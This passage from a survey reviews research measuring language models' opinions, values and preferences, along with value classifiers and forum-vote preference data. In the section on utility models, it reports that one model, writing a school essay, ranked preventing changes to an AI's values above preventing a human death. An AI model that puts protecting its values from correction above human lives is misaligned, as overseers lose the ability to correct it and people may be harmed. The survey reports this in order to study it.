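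The researcher then measures the distance between the two distributions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement that turns one distribution into the other, counting the share of answers moved times the number of places they move. To match the model's answers, another 50% of the human answers must move to the fourth option. Moving 20% from the third option adds 0.2, moving 20% from the second adds 0.4, and moving 10% from the first adds 0.3, for a total of 0.9. The largest possible distance on a four-point scale is 3, when everyone chooses one end and the model always chooses the other. The normalised distance is therefore 0.9 / 3 = 0.30, and the agreement is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The model's agreement with that population is the average over all questions.

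This measure accounts for the order of the options. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that always answers one step lower scores 0.67, and a model that always answers "not at all" scores 0. Many other distance measures would give both models the same score.

A model with no opinion can still score well, though. If it gave each option 25%, its agreement with the people in the example would be 0.87. Looking only at the probabilities of the option letters can also hide what a model would normally write. A model might begin its answer with C 2% of the time, with D 8%, and with a sentence about having no opinions the other 90%. Santurkar and colleagues used only the listed options and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 100%, which would give this model 20% for C and 80% for D, the same as in the example.

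### What the comparisons found

Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 questions in 15 polls by the American pollster Pew Research Center and the answers given by 60 demographic groups. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long since superseded. Every group agreed with the American public as a whole more closely than any model did. Most models agreed with the public about as little as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

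Models trained on human feedback agreed less with people's opinions than base models, which developers train only to continue text. OpenAI's base model davinci had an agreement of 0.77 with both liberals and very conservative people. For text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained on human feedback, agreement was 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with very conservative people. Agreement was lower with both groups, although researchers often cite this result as evidence that feedback makes models more left-leaning. The model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and gave Joe Biden an approval rate above 99%. Its answers resembled the most common opinion among liberals and moderates much more than the range of opinions those groups hold.

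The small base model ada had the highest agreement of all nine models with every political and income group, possibly because its answers were spread almost evenly across the options. When the researchers told the models which group to answer for, most moved somewhat closer to that group, but ada did not. The gaps in agreement between groups remained. Later work uses the same technique to imitate individual respondents.

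The models' opinions also varied by topic. The group a model agreed with most overall remained its closest match on 39% to 62% of topics, depending on the model. Even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, an academic survey of people's beliefs in many countries. They tested one Anthropic model and compared its answers with people's using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the probability of each answer option and ignores the order of the options. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.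 Even with the questions translated into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, its answers weren't closest to those of people who speak that language.

Naming a country in the prompt had more effect, but partly by producing stereotypes. When asked how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74%, but only about 31% of Russians had chosen that answer. An average agreement score can improve while some answers become more stereotyped, so Durmus and colleagues advise caution about using surveys not designed for language models.

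The largest recent measurement is *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers 106 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers put 150,000 queries to each model and compared the results with about 95,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey. They converted both into scores on ten basic values, such as tradition, power and self-direction, and compared the distributions of these scores for each model and country using a version of the Wasserstein distance. The two most different countries were 0.48 apart, and most models were further than that from even the closest country. Nearly all of the gap between models and countries came from differences in average scores. The models' answers also varied little, and 11 of 21 representative models had a smaller spread than any country.

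Zhang and colleagues conclude that models share a narrow set of values outside the human range. This conclusion depends heavily on the conversion used to compare the models' responses to 625 researcher-designed scenarios with people's survey answers. Any mismatch between the two kinds of scores would shift all the models in the same direction. The models also vary more than the conclusion suggests. The researchers sorted the human respondents into five types, and the two Claude 4.6 models, Sonnet and Opus, were classified as different types.

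### Forced choices and free answers

These comparisons all assume that a model's answer to a fixed question reflects what it would write elsewhere. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places people on a left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian scale. Respondents must agree or disagree with 62 propositions, with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier papers that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts intended to force a choice.

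Without a prompt forcing them to choose, four of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested never picked an option, and the model that answered most often did so for 76% of the propositions. The researchers read 100 of the responses that didn't count as valid answers. In 95 of them the model said it couldn't express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. The GPT-4 models gave almost no valid answers under any prompt, while the Llama 2 models complied with simple instructions to choose but stopped when the prompt added that the user would lose their job if the model didn't.

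Small changes in wording also changed the results. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, its position on the map moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Both models in this part of the study still stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings.

The researchers then asked the same two models for free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each proposition. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral 7B did the same on 23. No proposition changed in the other direction, so the format probably explains part of the difference. A model may tend to agree when it has to pick an option, or to object when it has to write an opinion piece, regardless of the topic. In free text too, slight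 changes to the prompt reversed GPT-3.5's stance on 13 propositions. Röttger and colleagues recommend using tests that resemble actual use and limiting claims to the conditions tested.

Some researchers still defend forced choice. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Political Compass Test because it allows consistent large-scale comparison, and cites earlier evidence that models lean the same way on different political tests. If those tests share a multiple-choice format, they would also share its biases, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The paper limits its claims to positions on the Political Compass Test, which answers part of Röttger and colleagues' objection.

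### Average agreement and linked opinions

A researcher who accepts the survey format must still decide how to get answers from the model. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small models in English, German and Czech. He either asked for a score alone or had the model explain its reasoning first. He also varied how tokens were chosen, using either greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, or sampling according to the tokens' probabilities, as chatbots usually do. The table gives the average squared difference between one Mistral model's scores and those of American respondents.

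| | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Reasoning first | 0.188 | 0.022 |

On the same measure, American and British opinion are 0.009 apart, and German and Iranian opinion are 0.069 apart. The same model's answers can therefore seem about as close to American opinion as another Western country's, or much further from it than German opinion is from Iranian, depending on the method.

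Even a model that matches a population on every question can miss how people's answers are related. Suppose half of a population says yes to two questions and the other half says no to both. A model that answers each question at random would match the population on each one, but its answers to the two would be unrelated. In real surveys, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home.

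Libovický's self-correlation distance measures how closely the connections between a model's answers match those between people's answers. He calculated the correlation between each pair of questions across human respondents, did the same across repeated runs of the model, and measured the overall difference between the two sets. Any two of the human populations he compared were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart. The Mistral setup with the best average agreement was 1.62 from the Americans. Its answers were more strongly correlated with each other than people's were, which suggests that each run followed a pattern too rigidly.

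The comparison treats each run of one program as a person, which is debatable. Libovický asked all the questions in a single conversation, so earlier answers could have influenced later ones. Having few runs would also inflate the distance, since with 50 runs, unrelated questions would typically show a correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative, by chance. But the main point doesn't depend on the exact distances, because averages for each question don't show which opinions go together.

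### Utility models fitted to a model's choices

Unstable survey answers could mean that models have no consistent preferences, or that questionnaires are a poor way to find them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the case for consistent preferences. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and required each model to name the one it preferred. They presented each pair in both orders, pooled the answers, and fitted a version of Thurstone's model. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and

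P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ uses the normal curve to turn the result into a probability. If utilities estimated from some choices predict the model's other choices well, the preferences are coherent.

The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with the 25% expected from random choices. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. *AI Revealed Preferences* found the same trend in newer models' choices between tasks, with more capable models showing stronger preferences and fewer circles.

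Coherence of this kind is good evidence that the answers aren't random, but weaker evidence that a model has values of its own. A program that had learned how people usually rank such outcomes would also produce few circular rankings. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data may explain why models' utilities become more similar as the models get larger.

The most striking results in "Utility Engineering" are exchange rates, including an estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. These rates come from a fitted curve in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so they are very sensitive to how much a model's choices depend on that number. Suppose a model chooses to save ten Americans over one American only 63% of the time, and one Japanese person over one American also 63% of the time. If the fitted utilities have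 equal variances, the exchange rate is ten to one. A mild preference between countries can therefore produce an exchange rate that looks like extreme bias when the model's response to the number of lives is similarly weak.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether models' preferences stay the same when the task changes. They gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same choices in a neutral prompt and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The ranking of 50 outcomes stayed much the same overall, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. They also calculated exchange rates between outcomes by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For a typical pair, the highest rate across the five contexts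 was about 2.5 times the lowest.

Some of the changes concern questions important to AI safety. In the school essay context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. In the neutral, news and Reddit contexts, it didn't rank them that way for any region. Wording alone doesn't seem to explain the differences. In a separate test of how models rank countries, changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons for one Llama model, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the prompt.

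A new context could change a model's preferences, or only its estimate of what the user wants. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't distinguish these explanations. A good ghostwriter would also make different choices for a Reddit post and a school essay. Either way, the effect on readers is the same, and results from the neutral prompt are a poor guide to it because the neutral rankings were among the least typical of the five.

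Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found inconsistent preferences even within a fixed context. They repeatedly asked seven models to compare items within four sets of 50. One set came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. If a model has one ranking and the same amount of noise for every item, and it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C at least as strongly as it prefers A to B or B to C. Nearly every model broke this rule more often than chance would explain.

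Mazeika and colleagues allow each outcome's utility a different amount of noise, so their formula could produce some violations of the rule. But no single set of average utilities can produce a full circle like the one with the athlete. Chawla and colleagues propose instead that a model has several rankings, each consistent in itself, and uses one or another each time it answers. The choices between three responses in the previous section work the same way, except that the rankings belong to different groups of raters. On the Moral Machine questions, Chawla and colleagues estimated the equivalent of 4.9 equally common rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2.6 for people and 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B.

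They interpret the rankings as plural preferences, which a model may acquire from authors and raters with different values. Their results on factual questions cast doubt on this. Explaining OLMo 3 7B's answers about which American city has more people took the equivalent of 4.9 rankings, although values are irrelevant to that question. Even if several rankings predict a model's choices better than one, they could just as well represent different rules of thumb or patterns of error as different moral outlooks.

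### Testing answers that have no correct value

The dispute over forced choice is hard to settle because nobody knows a model's true opinion, if it has one. Economists have a similar problem when they ask people how much they would pay for something with no market price, such as cleaner rivers. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies the tests that economists developed for such surveys to language models.

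| Test | Question about people | Question about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical validity | Do answers change as economic theory predicts? | Do answers depend on what should matter and not on what shouldn't? |
| Convergent validity | Do different measures of a value give similar results? | Do different prompts and formats give similar results? |
| Criterion validity | Do people really pay what they say they would? | Do the model's actions match its answers? |
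| Reliability | Do people give the same answer again? | Do repeated runs and new versions give the same answer? |
| Incentive compatibility | Does the format reward honest answers? | Does the format reward telling users what they want to hear? |
| Consequentiality | Do people think the survey has real effects? | Does the model behave differently if the stakes seem real? |

Röttger and colleagues compared models' multiple-choice answers with their free-text answers to the same propositions. This tests convergent validity, which is whether two ways of measuring the same thing give the same result. For GPT-3.5 and Mistral, the two kinds of answer did not match on about a third of the propositions.

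Alexander and Kling tried several of the tests on six models, using a published survey about water quality. Each model advised a household whether to vote for an improvement that would cost it between $20 and $3,000 a year in tax. They asked for advice because an adviser who recommends paying less for a policy that delivers more has made a mistake, whereas a respondent might just have unusual tastes. The simplest requirement is that support falls as the tax rises. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote all 600 times, even when the tax was $3,000 and the household earned $75,000. GPT-4o mini still recommended a yes vote 87% of the time when the tax was $3,000. Support fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

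A model must also value cleaning up a whole region at least as much as cleaning up the local part of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region less in five of the eight comparisons that could be scored. The two newest models met the requirement in all of their scored comparisons.

The flat results could reflect the same bias toward agreement that may have affected the Political Compass Test. When Alexander and Kling asked four of the models for the highest tax worth paying, Haiku's typical answers were between $575 and $1,650, although it had voted yes at $3,000. They haven't yet tested whether swapping the order of "yes" and "no" changes the votes.

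These tests can expose answers that make no sense, but they can't show that sensible answers are right. Sonnet 5's values for the improvements were about four times as high as people's, and Terra's were about six times as high. Neither the human nor the model figures are known to be correct, and a model could pass the tests by applying a simple rule, such as recommending a fixed share of income.

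### Opinions and preferred responses

Together, the studies support claims about the broad direction of a model's answers more than claims about exact amounts. It is fairly stable which political quadrant a model's answers fall in, and that it ranks nuclear war below a gift of money. Exact figures, such as its distance from American opinion or the rate at which it trades some lives for others, hold only for a particular prompt, context and method of obtaining answers.

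Even a perfect measure of a model's opinions wouldn't show which responses people prefer. The agreement score measures how well a model represents a population, which is different from how often a user would see their own view in its answers. In the four-option example, a model that exactly reproduced the distribution of human answers would have an agreement of 1, but its answer would match a randomly chosen person's only 30% of the time. A model that always gave the third option would match 40% of people, but its agreement would be only 0.77.

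Users may not want a model to repeat their own view. Someone who supports the death penalty might prefer a clear explanation of both sides to a clumsy defence of their position. Many of the responses that Röttger and colleagues had to count as invalid gave both sides. To find out whether people prefer such responses, researchers would have to show readers these responses alongside one-sided answers and ask them to choose.

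## Values and moral judgments predicted from what people write

To build a value classifier, researchers ask people to read posts or arguments and label the values they find in them. A program learns which wordings go with which labels, then labels new texts. Most of the work that Kirk and colleagues put in their "predict" group uses this method.

Annotators label the text, so their labels are direct evidence only of what it expresses. Claims about what its author values or what its readers would approve of need further data. For example, a charity's press officer might write a post that appeals to patriotism because such posts raise money. The post expresses loyalty, but the press officer may not care much about loyalty herself, and half of the people who see the post may dislike it.

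### The labels

Most of the labels come from two psychological theories. Moral foundations theory traces moral judgments to five kinds of intuition: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, which some datasets call sanctity. Each pairs a virtue with a vice, such as care with harm or loyalty with betrayal. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values also covers aims that aren't especially moral, such as achievement and pleasure. It originally had ten values. A later version has 19 and separates, for example, personal security from the security of society, which moral foundations theory doesn't do. Under either theory, a text can have several labels or none.

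### Moral content in tweets

*Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known dataset of this kind, with 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, Hurricane Sandy and the 2016 US presidential election. Thirteen trained undergraduates, ten of them liberal to some degree, labelled the tweets. At least three of them read each tweet and marked each of the ten virtues and vices as present or absent. Moral language is rare on Twitter, so the researchers mostly picked tweets whose wording was close to one of the virtues or vices. The corpus therefore can't show how common moral language is.

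The annotators often disagreed. Hoover and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Across all labels, kappa ranged from 0.16 for tweets about All Lives Matter to 0.38 for tweets about Black Lives Matter. Kappa tends to be low when a label is rare, so they also calculated an adjusted version, which ranged from 0.20 to 0.52.

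The adjusted kappa can make agreement look stronger than it is. For purity in the tweets collected for hate speech research, it is 0.98, while ordinary kappa is 0.10. The adjusted score means that two annotators gave the same answer 99% of the time. But the majority found purity in only six of almost 5,000 tweets, so nearly all of this agreement is about tweets in which nobody saw purity. The researchers also deliberately allowed some disagreement. They consider moral content partly subjective, so they told annotators not to adopt shortcuts that would raise agreement at the expense of their own judgment.

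They then trained classifiers to predict the majority's labels and scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. F1 is high only if a classifier finds most of the texts that have a label and is usually right when it assigns one. The best classifier, a small neural network of a type now out of date, scored 0.80 at detecting whether a tweet had any moral content. It scored lower at identifying the foundation, with 0.70 for fairness, 0.63 for care, 0.47 for authority, 0.43 for loyalty and 0.41 for purity. Scores also varied widely by topic. For authority, the same type of network scored 0.83 on Black Lives Matter tweets and 0.19 on tweets about the Baltimore protests, even though it was trained separately for each topic.

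### Values behind arguments

An argument gives a reason as well as a position, which should make the underlying value easier to find. In the dataset that Kiesel and colleagues published in 2022, each argument has a conclusion, a stance for or against it, and a premise. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues added arguments from religious texts, newspaper editorials, online democracy platforms and other sources, and had three crowdworkers check every argument for 54 values. A standard classifier did better on the enlarged dataset than on the original. Assigning every value to every argument did worse, so easier labels don't explain the classifier's improvement.

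The ValueEval competition of 2023 grouped the values into 20 categories. *Rudolf Christoph Eucken at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (2023) describes an entry that combined three models and reached an F1 of 0.48, against 0.42 for the baseline. The task is difficult partly because the right label is often debatable. For example, the annotators applied the label "tradition" to an argument that homeschooling should be banned because it "denies children critical life skills and peer interactions". When Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave the same argument to GPT-4o mini in *MoVa*, the model left tradition out, which they consider plausible.

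Values are even harder to predict from single sentences. The 2024 version of ValueEval uses sentences from news articles and political manifestos, labelled with Schwartz's 19 values, and about half of the sentences have no label. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) compared small trained classifiers with language models of 12 billion to 123 billion parameters that received instructions but no labelled examples. The best trained classifier had an average F1 of 0.31 across the values, and the best language model had 0.24. The researchers therefore describe the language models' scores as a lower bound.

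The value a sentence expresses often depends on the surrounding text. In one article, a minister argues that keeping up living standards requires immigration. Given only this sentence, a classifier labelled it as caring for others. Given the whole article and some definitions of societal security, it chose societal security, as the annotators had. Across the test set, adding the whole document raised the smaller trained classifier's score from 0.26 to 0.29, and adding short explanations of the values raised it to 0.31. Randomly chosen explanations helped this classifier almost as much as relevant ones, so it probably learned more from them about the labelling scheme than about the particular sentence.

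### Large language models and the choice of correct labels

Two 2025 papers by the same two authors reach opposite conclusions about language models, despite using some of the same data. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) found that language models miss much of the moral content that a trained classifier finds. A month later, *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) ranked language models among the top 25% of human annotators in most comparisons.

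The two papers probably conflict mostly because they define a correct label differently. The first counts a foundation as present if any annotator marked it. The second estimates how often each annotator misses a label or adds one wrongly, and uses these error rates to calculate the probability that the text has the label. If one annotator in four marks a tweet for purity, it counts as purity under the first rule but may not under the second. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4 on the Twitter corpus.

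| Foundation | Labels missed, any-annotator rule | Labels missed, estimated labels | False alarms, any-annotator rule | False alarms, estimated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 25% | 7% | 34% | 36% |
| Fairness | 32% | 9% | 20% | 26% |
| Loyalty | 68% | 20% | 8% | 19% |
| Authority | 58% | 15% | 14% | 25% |
| Purity | 65% | 8% | 10% | 12% |

Differences in prompts may explain some of the gap. But the same model can appear to miss either most appeals to purity or almost none, depending on how researchers combine the annotators' answers.

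Neither rule is neutral. Under the any-annotator rule, one person's odd reading is enough to label a text. The second paper included the language model as an extra annotator in its estimate, so the model's own answers helped decide what was correct. This matters most for that study's news dataset, which has about 1.3 human annotations per text. The models ranked very high on that dataset for detecting whether a text had any moral content. On Reddit comments, which trained coders had labelled more thoroughly, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the bottom for the same task. However, an independent expert agreed with the models in most of a selection of disputed cases, which is some evidence that annotators overlook moral content.

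Comparing a model with individual annotators also makes the model look better than it is. As with choices between responses, a model that predicts only the average will beat individual people, even if all their readings are reasonable. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a language model's labels for 4,503 posts had a typical error of 1.45 relative to the annotators' consensus, compared with 1.74 for individual annotators.

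Readers may disagree too much about the values in a text for an average of their labels to be useful. For *Whose Values?* (2025), 1,079 people labelled 5,211 social media posts with Schwartz's values, and they agreed little with each other or with language models. When the researchers modelled the differences between readers, people agreed with the resulting predictions more than with each other. This suggests that the values a post expresses depend partly on the reader, and that a classifier trained on pooled labels predicts how a typical annotator would read it.

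### Transfer to other topics and platforms

A classifier should recognise loyalty in a new debate if it has learned general signs of loyalty, but not if it has learned only the names and slogans that go with loyalty in one debate. Hoover and colleagues give the example of Freddie Gray, whose death in police custody set off the Baltimore protests. His name probably has a different moral significance in tweets about Black Lives Matter than in tweets about All Lives Matter. They advise researchers studying a new topic to label some posts about it first and add these to the training data.

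Skórski and Landowska's trained classifier performed worse when moved between Twitter and Reddit. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a text with the label a higher score than a text without it, fell by roughly 0.05 to 0.15, depending on the moral foundation. For authority in tweets, for example, it fell from 0.90 to 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Prompting a language model avoids the need to train on one platform's text, and often transfers better to new sources. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to judge all five moral foundations in one prompt instead of asking about each separately. On Reddit comments, this raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for purity. An older classifier trained on Twitter, Reddit and news was better on those sources, but the prompt scored higher on three of four new datasets, including short moral rules and scenarios written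 by psychologists. Training GPT-4o mini on 50 or 300 labelled texts often made it worse on new material. Even when the training used 30,000 texts, the model without this training was the best method in 12 of 20 comparisons.

Newer training methods have narrowed the difference. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on foundation labels and on annotators' marks of the words that justified them. Its AUC was between 0.73 and 0.89 on five datasets it had not been trained on. It beat the older classifier on all five, but the MoVa prompt scored higher on the psychologists' scenarios, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.89. The new model's F1 on the same five datasets was lower than its AUC, between 0.38 and 0.67. A classifier can rank texts well and still make many mistakes in yes-or-no labelling, particularly with rare labels.

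The language models in these tests are all more than a year old, so current ones may do better. But newer models can't resolve disagreements between annotators, and a higher score against one group's labels could mean only that a model matches that group's habits more closely.

### From the text to its author

Hoover and colleagues distinguish their task from inferring people's traits, and they warn in their coding guide that people signal moral values both sincerely and insincerely. To find out what an author values, researchers need a measure of the author that doesn't come from the text.

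In *A Societal Sentiment Analysis* (2017), Maheshwari, Reganti and colleagues had participants fill in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, rating how much they resembled each of several briefly described people with different aims. The researchers then trained classifiers to predict the results from the same participants' essays or posts on Facebook and Twitter. This tests claims about authors better than any number of labelled tweets would, because the classifier can be wrong about a person even when every reader agrees about the posts.

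The questionnaire also has weaknesses. Someone who likes to appear generous may answer generously and post generously, and a classifier could then predict the answers without revealing much about how the person behaves. The items also overlap. Chen and colleagues' model scored the 40 items of one version and rated 17 as relevant to more than one value. For example, an item about being curious and trying to understand things scored highly for both self-direction and stimulation (the desire for novelty). These scores come from a model, not from respondents, but they suggest that when a classifier confuses neighbouring values, the cause may be the questionnaire as much as the classifier.

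Many applications average the labels on a user's posts instead of using a questionnaire. Fu and Rizoiu built moral profiles of Twitter users this way. They checked the method on 100 tweets that people had labelled, which supports the accuracy of the labels but not inferring a person's values from their posts. A nurse who tweets mostly about hospital deaths will have a profile high in care and harm, whatever her other values. Yeste and Rosso discourage using value classifiers to profile individuals because errors could harm people with minority or contested views.

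### From detecting values to predicting verdicts

Even correct value labels aren't enough to determine what someone concludes. In one Reddit comment from Skorski and Landowska's study, the commenter tells someone whose cat is missing to report a theft and cut contact with their boyfriend. The commenter also says that waiting a week makes the case close to "ESH", the forum's shorthand for everyone being in the wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the comment with care, fairness and authority. Another commenter could appeal to the same values and blame only the boyfriend.

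*Scruples*, the Reddit dataset by Lourie and colleagues, contains readers' verdicts on anecdotes rather than value labels. It has about 625,000 verdicts, or roughly 20 per anecdote. Models from 2020 did considerably better on simplified situations than on the full anecdotes. Their scores were well below the maximum that Lourie and colleagues estimated was possible given readers' disagreement, so disagreement alone doesn't explain the models' errors.

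*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, a model that answered moral questions from the public. It was trained on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments, including material from *Scruples*. A user could type in an action, and Delphi would return a short verdict such as "it's wrong". Crowdworkers accepted about 92% of its answers in the developers' tests, but users soon found that they could reverse a verdict by adding a pleasant phrase. For example, Delphi returned a favourable verdict on genocide if the user added that it made everybody happy.

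Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, objected to the goal of training models like Delphi to make ethical judgments, as well as to Delphi's errors. Pooled judgments from crowdworkers describe what those workers tended to think. Treating them as ethical judgments turns a majority opinion into a standard and hides disagreement among the workers. On this view, a more accurate Delphi would have the same problem, and might be more harmful because people would trust it more.

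Delphi's developers replied that they had built a descriptive model of people's moral judgments, mostly those of American crowdworkers, and had never meant it to give advice or act as an authority. They also argued that AI systems already make choices with moral consequences and so need some ability to recognise human norms. Their description of the data is reasonable, since the 92% figure measures how often people like the annotators accept an answer, which is useful to predict. But "it's wrong" reads as a verdict on the action. Reporting the percentage of people who would object would have fitted the developers' account better.

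### What readers endorse

A verdict on someone's behaviour also differs from approval of a text, since readers may agree with a post's conclusion but dislike the post. Fu and Rizoiu looked for signs of approval in retweets about COVID-19 from March and April 2020. They treated one user as endorsing another after more than five retweets, and trained a model to distinguish these pairs from pairs without an endorsement. The model's AUC was 0.84 when it used only the moral profile of the person being retweeted, and 0.72 when it used only the retweeter's profile.

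Fu and Rizoiu conclude that the moral framing of an author's posts matters more than the moral profile of the person endorsing them. However, a model given only the author's profile can't match it to a particular reader, and may just have learned what widely retweeted accounts post about. Adding moral profiles to a model that already had data on users' behaviour and interactions also raised its score only from 0.90 to 0.92.

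People tended to retweet authors whose profiles resembled their own, with a correlation of 0.46 for loyalty and 0.27 for purity. Shared values could produce this pattern, but so could shared subjects, because people who post about the same events often use the same moral language. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to show the same readers posts that make the same point in different moral terms.

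## Forum votes used as preference labels

In a forum thread, several people reply to the same post and readers vote each reply up or down. This allows a fairer comparison than retweets, which are hard to interpret because each retweeted post has its own subject. Forums hold millions of such threads, and researchers can use the votes for free. Developers have used these votes to train reward models since 2020.

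### From a thread to a preference pair

The post serves as the prompt, and two of its replies serve as the responses. The reply with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) is labelled as preferred. A reward model then trains on the pair with the Bradley–Terry loss, as it would on a rater's comparison. But a pair can be labelled this way even if nobody compared the two replies. Some readers see both, others see only one, and many never vote.

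Suppose someone asks a cooking forum why rice sticks to the pan. The first reply appears within ten minutes and gets 120 net votes. Another appears nine hours later and gets 15, so a label based on votes favours the first reply. But if 2,400 people read the first reply and 150 read the second, the first earned one net vote for every 20 readers and the second earned one for every 10. In that case, the label is probably wrong. Researchers usually can't check this, because they can see the votes on a reply but not how many people read it.

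Gao and colleagues found that early replies in a Reddit thread attract more votes and replies. Many forums also put the replies with the most votes at the top, where more people read them, so an early lead tends to grow.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Stanford researchers released in 2023, deals with this by including a pair of replies only if the one with the higher score was posted later. The later reply has had less time to collect votes, so a head start can't explain its lead. This rule excludes the rice example, but it would include the pair if the late reply had the 120 votes and the early one had 15. The dataset contains about 385,000 pairs from 18 Reddit communities, on subjects from cooking to legal advice.

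The rule removes the advantage of being posted earlier, but other advantages remain. A later reply can still have more readers if it arrives just as the post becomes popular, and its author can read the earlier replies and improve on them. The rule also favours pairs in which one reply was good enough to overcome a late start. These pairs are probably easier to judge than most, so a reward model's accuracy on them may overstate how well it would do on others.

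### The first reward models trained on votes

Gao and colleagues had taken a different approach three years earlier with DialogRPT, the ranker described in the section on the three kinds of research. They paired replies to the same comment only if the two appeared within an hour of each other and one had clearly more feedback. They never labelled a reply with more downvotes than upvotes as the preferred one. They trained a separate model to predict each kind of feedback: net votes, the number of direct replies, and the length of the longest conversation that followed.

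Across Reddit, the number of replies and the length of the conversation had a rank correlation of 0.86, but each had a correlation of only about 0.3 with net votes. A model trained on votes predicted the other two measures poorly. Gao and colleagues suggest that people who agree with a comment may vote for it and see no need to reply. Anyone training a chatbot on "feedback" must therefore decide whether it should write things people approve of or things they respond to.

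DialogRPT predicted all three measures of feedback better than the alternatives the researchers tried. One alternative ranked replies by the probability a dialogue model assigned them, which barely predicted feedback. Even averaging the typical feedback for each word in a reply worked better. Replies with words like "lol" and "wow" tended to get little feedback, and replies with question words tended to be followed by longer conversations. For the comment "I love NLP!", DialogRPT gave "Me too!" the lowest score on every measure and predicted the most votes for a reply that pointed to a textbook.

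Only about 88 million of the dataset's 133 million pairs compare two human replies by their feedback. The rest pair a human reply with a random or machine-written one, to train a separate model to recognize plausible replies. Gao and colleagues also showed people 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies, with five people judging each pair, and used their choices to decide how much weight to give each kind of feedback, rather than assuming that feedback equals preference. The combined score matched people's choices better than the alternatives did, but this doesn't show how well votes would have done without that adjustment.

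Vote data entered the training of general assistants with Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. The researchers, at Anthropic, wanted to reduce the number of expensive comparisons that a reward model needs from raters. They added a stage called preference model pre-training, in which a language model learns from millions of public pairs before it sees any rater data. Most of the pairs came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on programming, mathematics and many other subjects. Each answer there received the score

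score = log₂(1 + votes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer

An answer with a negative vote total scored −1. The researchers paired answers with different scores. The two replies about rice, with 120 and 15 votes, would score 7 and 4, so the earlier one would rank higher even if the person asking had accepted the other.

The logarithm reduces the effect of very large vote counts. Answers with 100 and 120 votes both score 7, so they can't form a pair, but answers with one and two votes score 1 and 2, so they can. Small differences therefore matter more between answers with few votes, where a single reader can decide the label.

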